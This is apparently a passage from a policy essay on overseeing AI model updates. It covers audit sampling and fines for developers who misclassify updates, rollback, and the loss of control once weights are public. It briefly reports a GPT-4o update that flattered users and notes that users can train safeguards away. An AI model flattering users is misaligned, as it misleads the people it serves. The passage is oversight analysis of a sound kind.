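If developers classify their own updates, the authority can fully review a random sample of those labelled small. If it reviewed 10 percent of them, a misclassified update would have a 10 percent chance of being reviewed. A developer that misclassified ten updates would have about a 65 percent chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

The penalty for misclassifying an update has to be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If avoiding a full review is worth $20 million to a developer and auditors check one in ten of the updates that skip it, the fine would have to exceed $200 million for cheating to lose money on average. This assumes that an audit always recognises a misclassified update. A developer might care more about losing the right to classify its own updates than about a fine.

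The extra work of auditing looks manageable. If 67 of 90 submissions a year received a short review, auditing a tenth of those 67 would add about seven full reviews a year. The authority could also audit updates that looked suspicious, such as a "minor" update that suddenly rose in the public rankings.

Audits deter dishonesty better than they catch honest mistakes. They would also normally finish after the release. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within four days of starting the rollout, long before a 30-day audit could have finished.

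### Rollback

Restoring an earlier version limits the damage from a mistake that every other check has missed. It works only if somebody notices the fault, the old version is still available, and the developer can replace the new one everywhere. OpenAI met all three conditions and still needed several days. Releasing an update to a small share of users first would expose fewer people, but OpenAI had tried that too and misread the result because the users liked the flattery.

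Rollback works best for faults that cause harm gradually. It is much less useful if a model gives someone a working cyberattack in the first hour. It may also restore a security flaw that led the developer to replace the earlier version. An easy rollback can therefore justify a lighter review of a change in tone or routine coding ability, but not of the removal of a safeguard against weapons.

### Once the weights are public

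All these remedies can work for a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can test each update, keep the old version, watch how people use the new one, and withdraw it. An authority can check the developer's records and order the developer to act.

Publishing the weights removes most of that control. Rollback fails because nobody can recall the copies. A random audit can still lead to a fine, but not to a withdrawal. Regression tests are useful before publication, but developers can learn little from them about how the model will behave after a user trains away its safeguards or somebody builds a new harness for it. A cumulative limit can bind the original developer and perhaps large companies that modify the model, but not thousands of anonymous users who each make a small change.

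A full review before the first publication would therefore have to use the best available harness as well as retrain the model. It should also leave a margin for better future harnesses, because the authority would not get another chance.

If an open model's weights are already public, a new version that is no more capable adds little danger, so a long review would do little to protect anyone. A more capable version does add danger, and the authority could measure how much more capable it is than the models people can already download. Releasing a safer version doesn't remove the danger of the old one, because anyone who prefers the weaker safeguards can keep using it.
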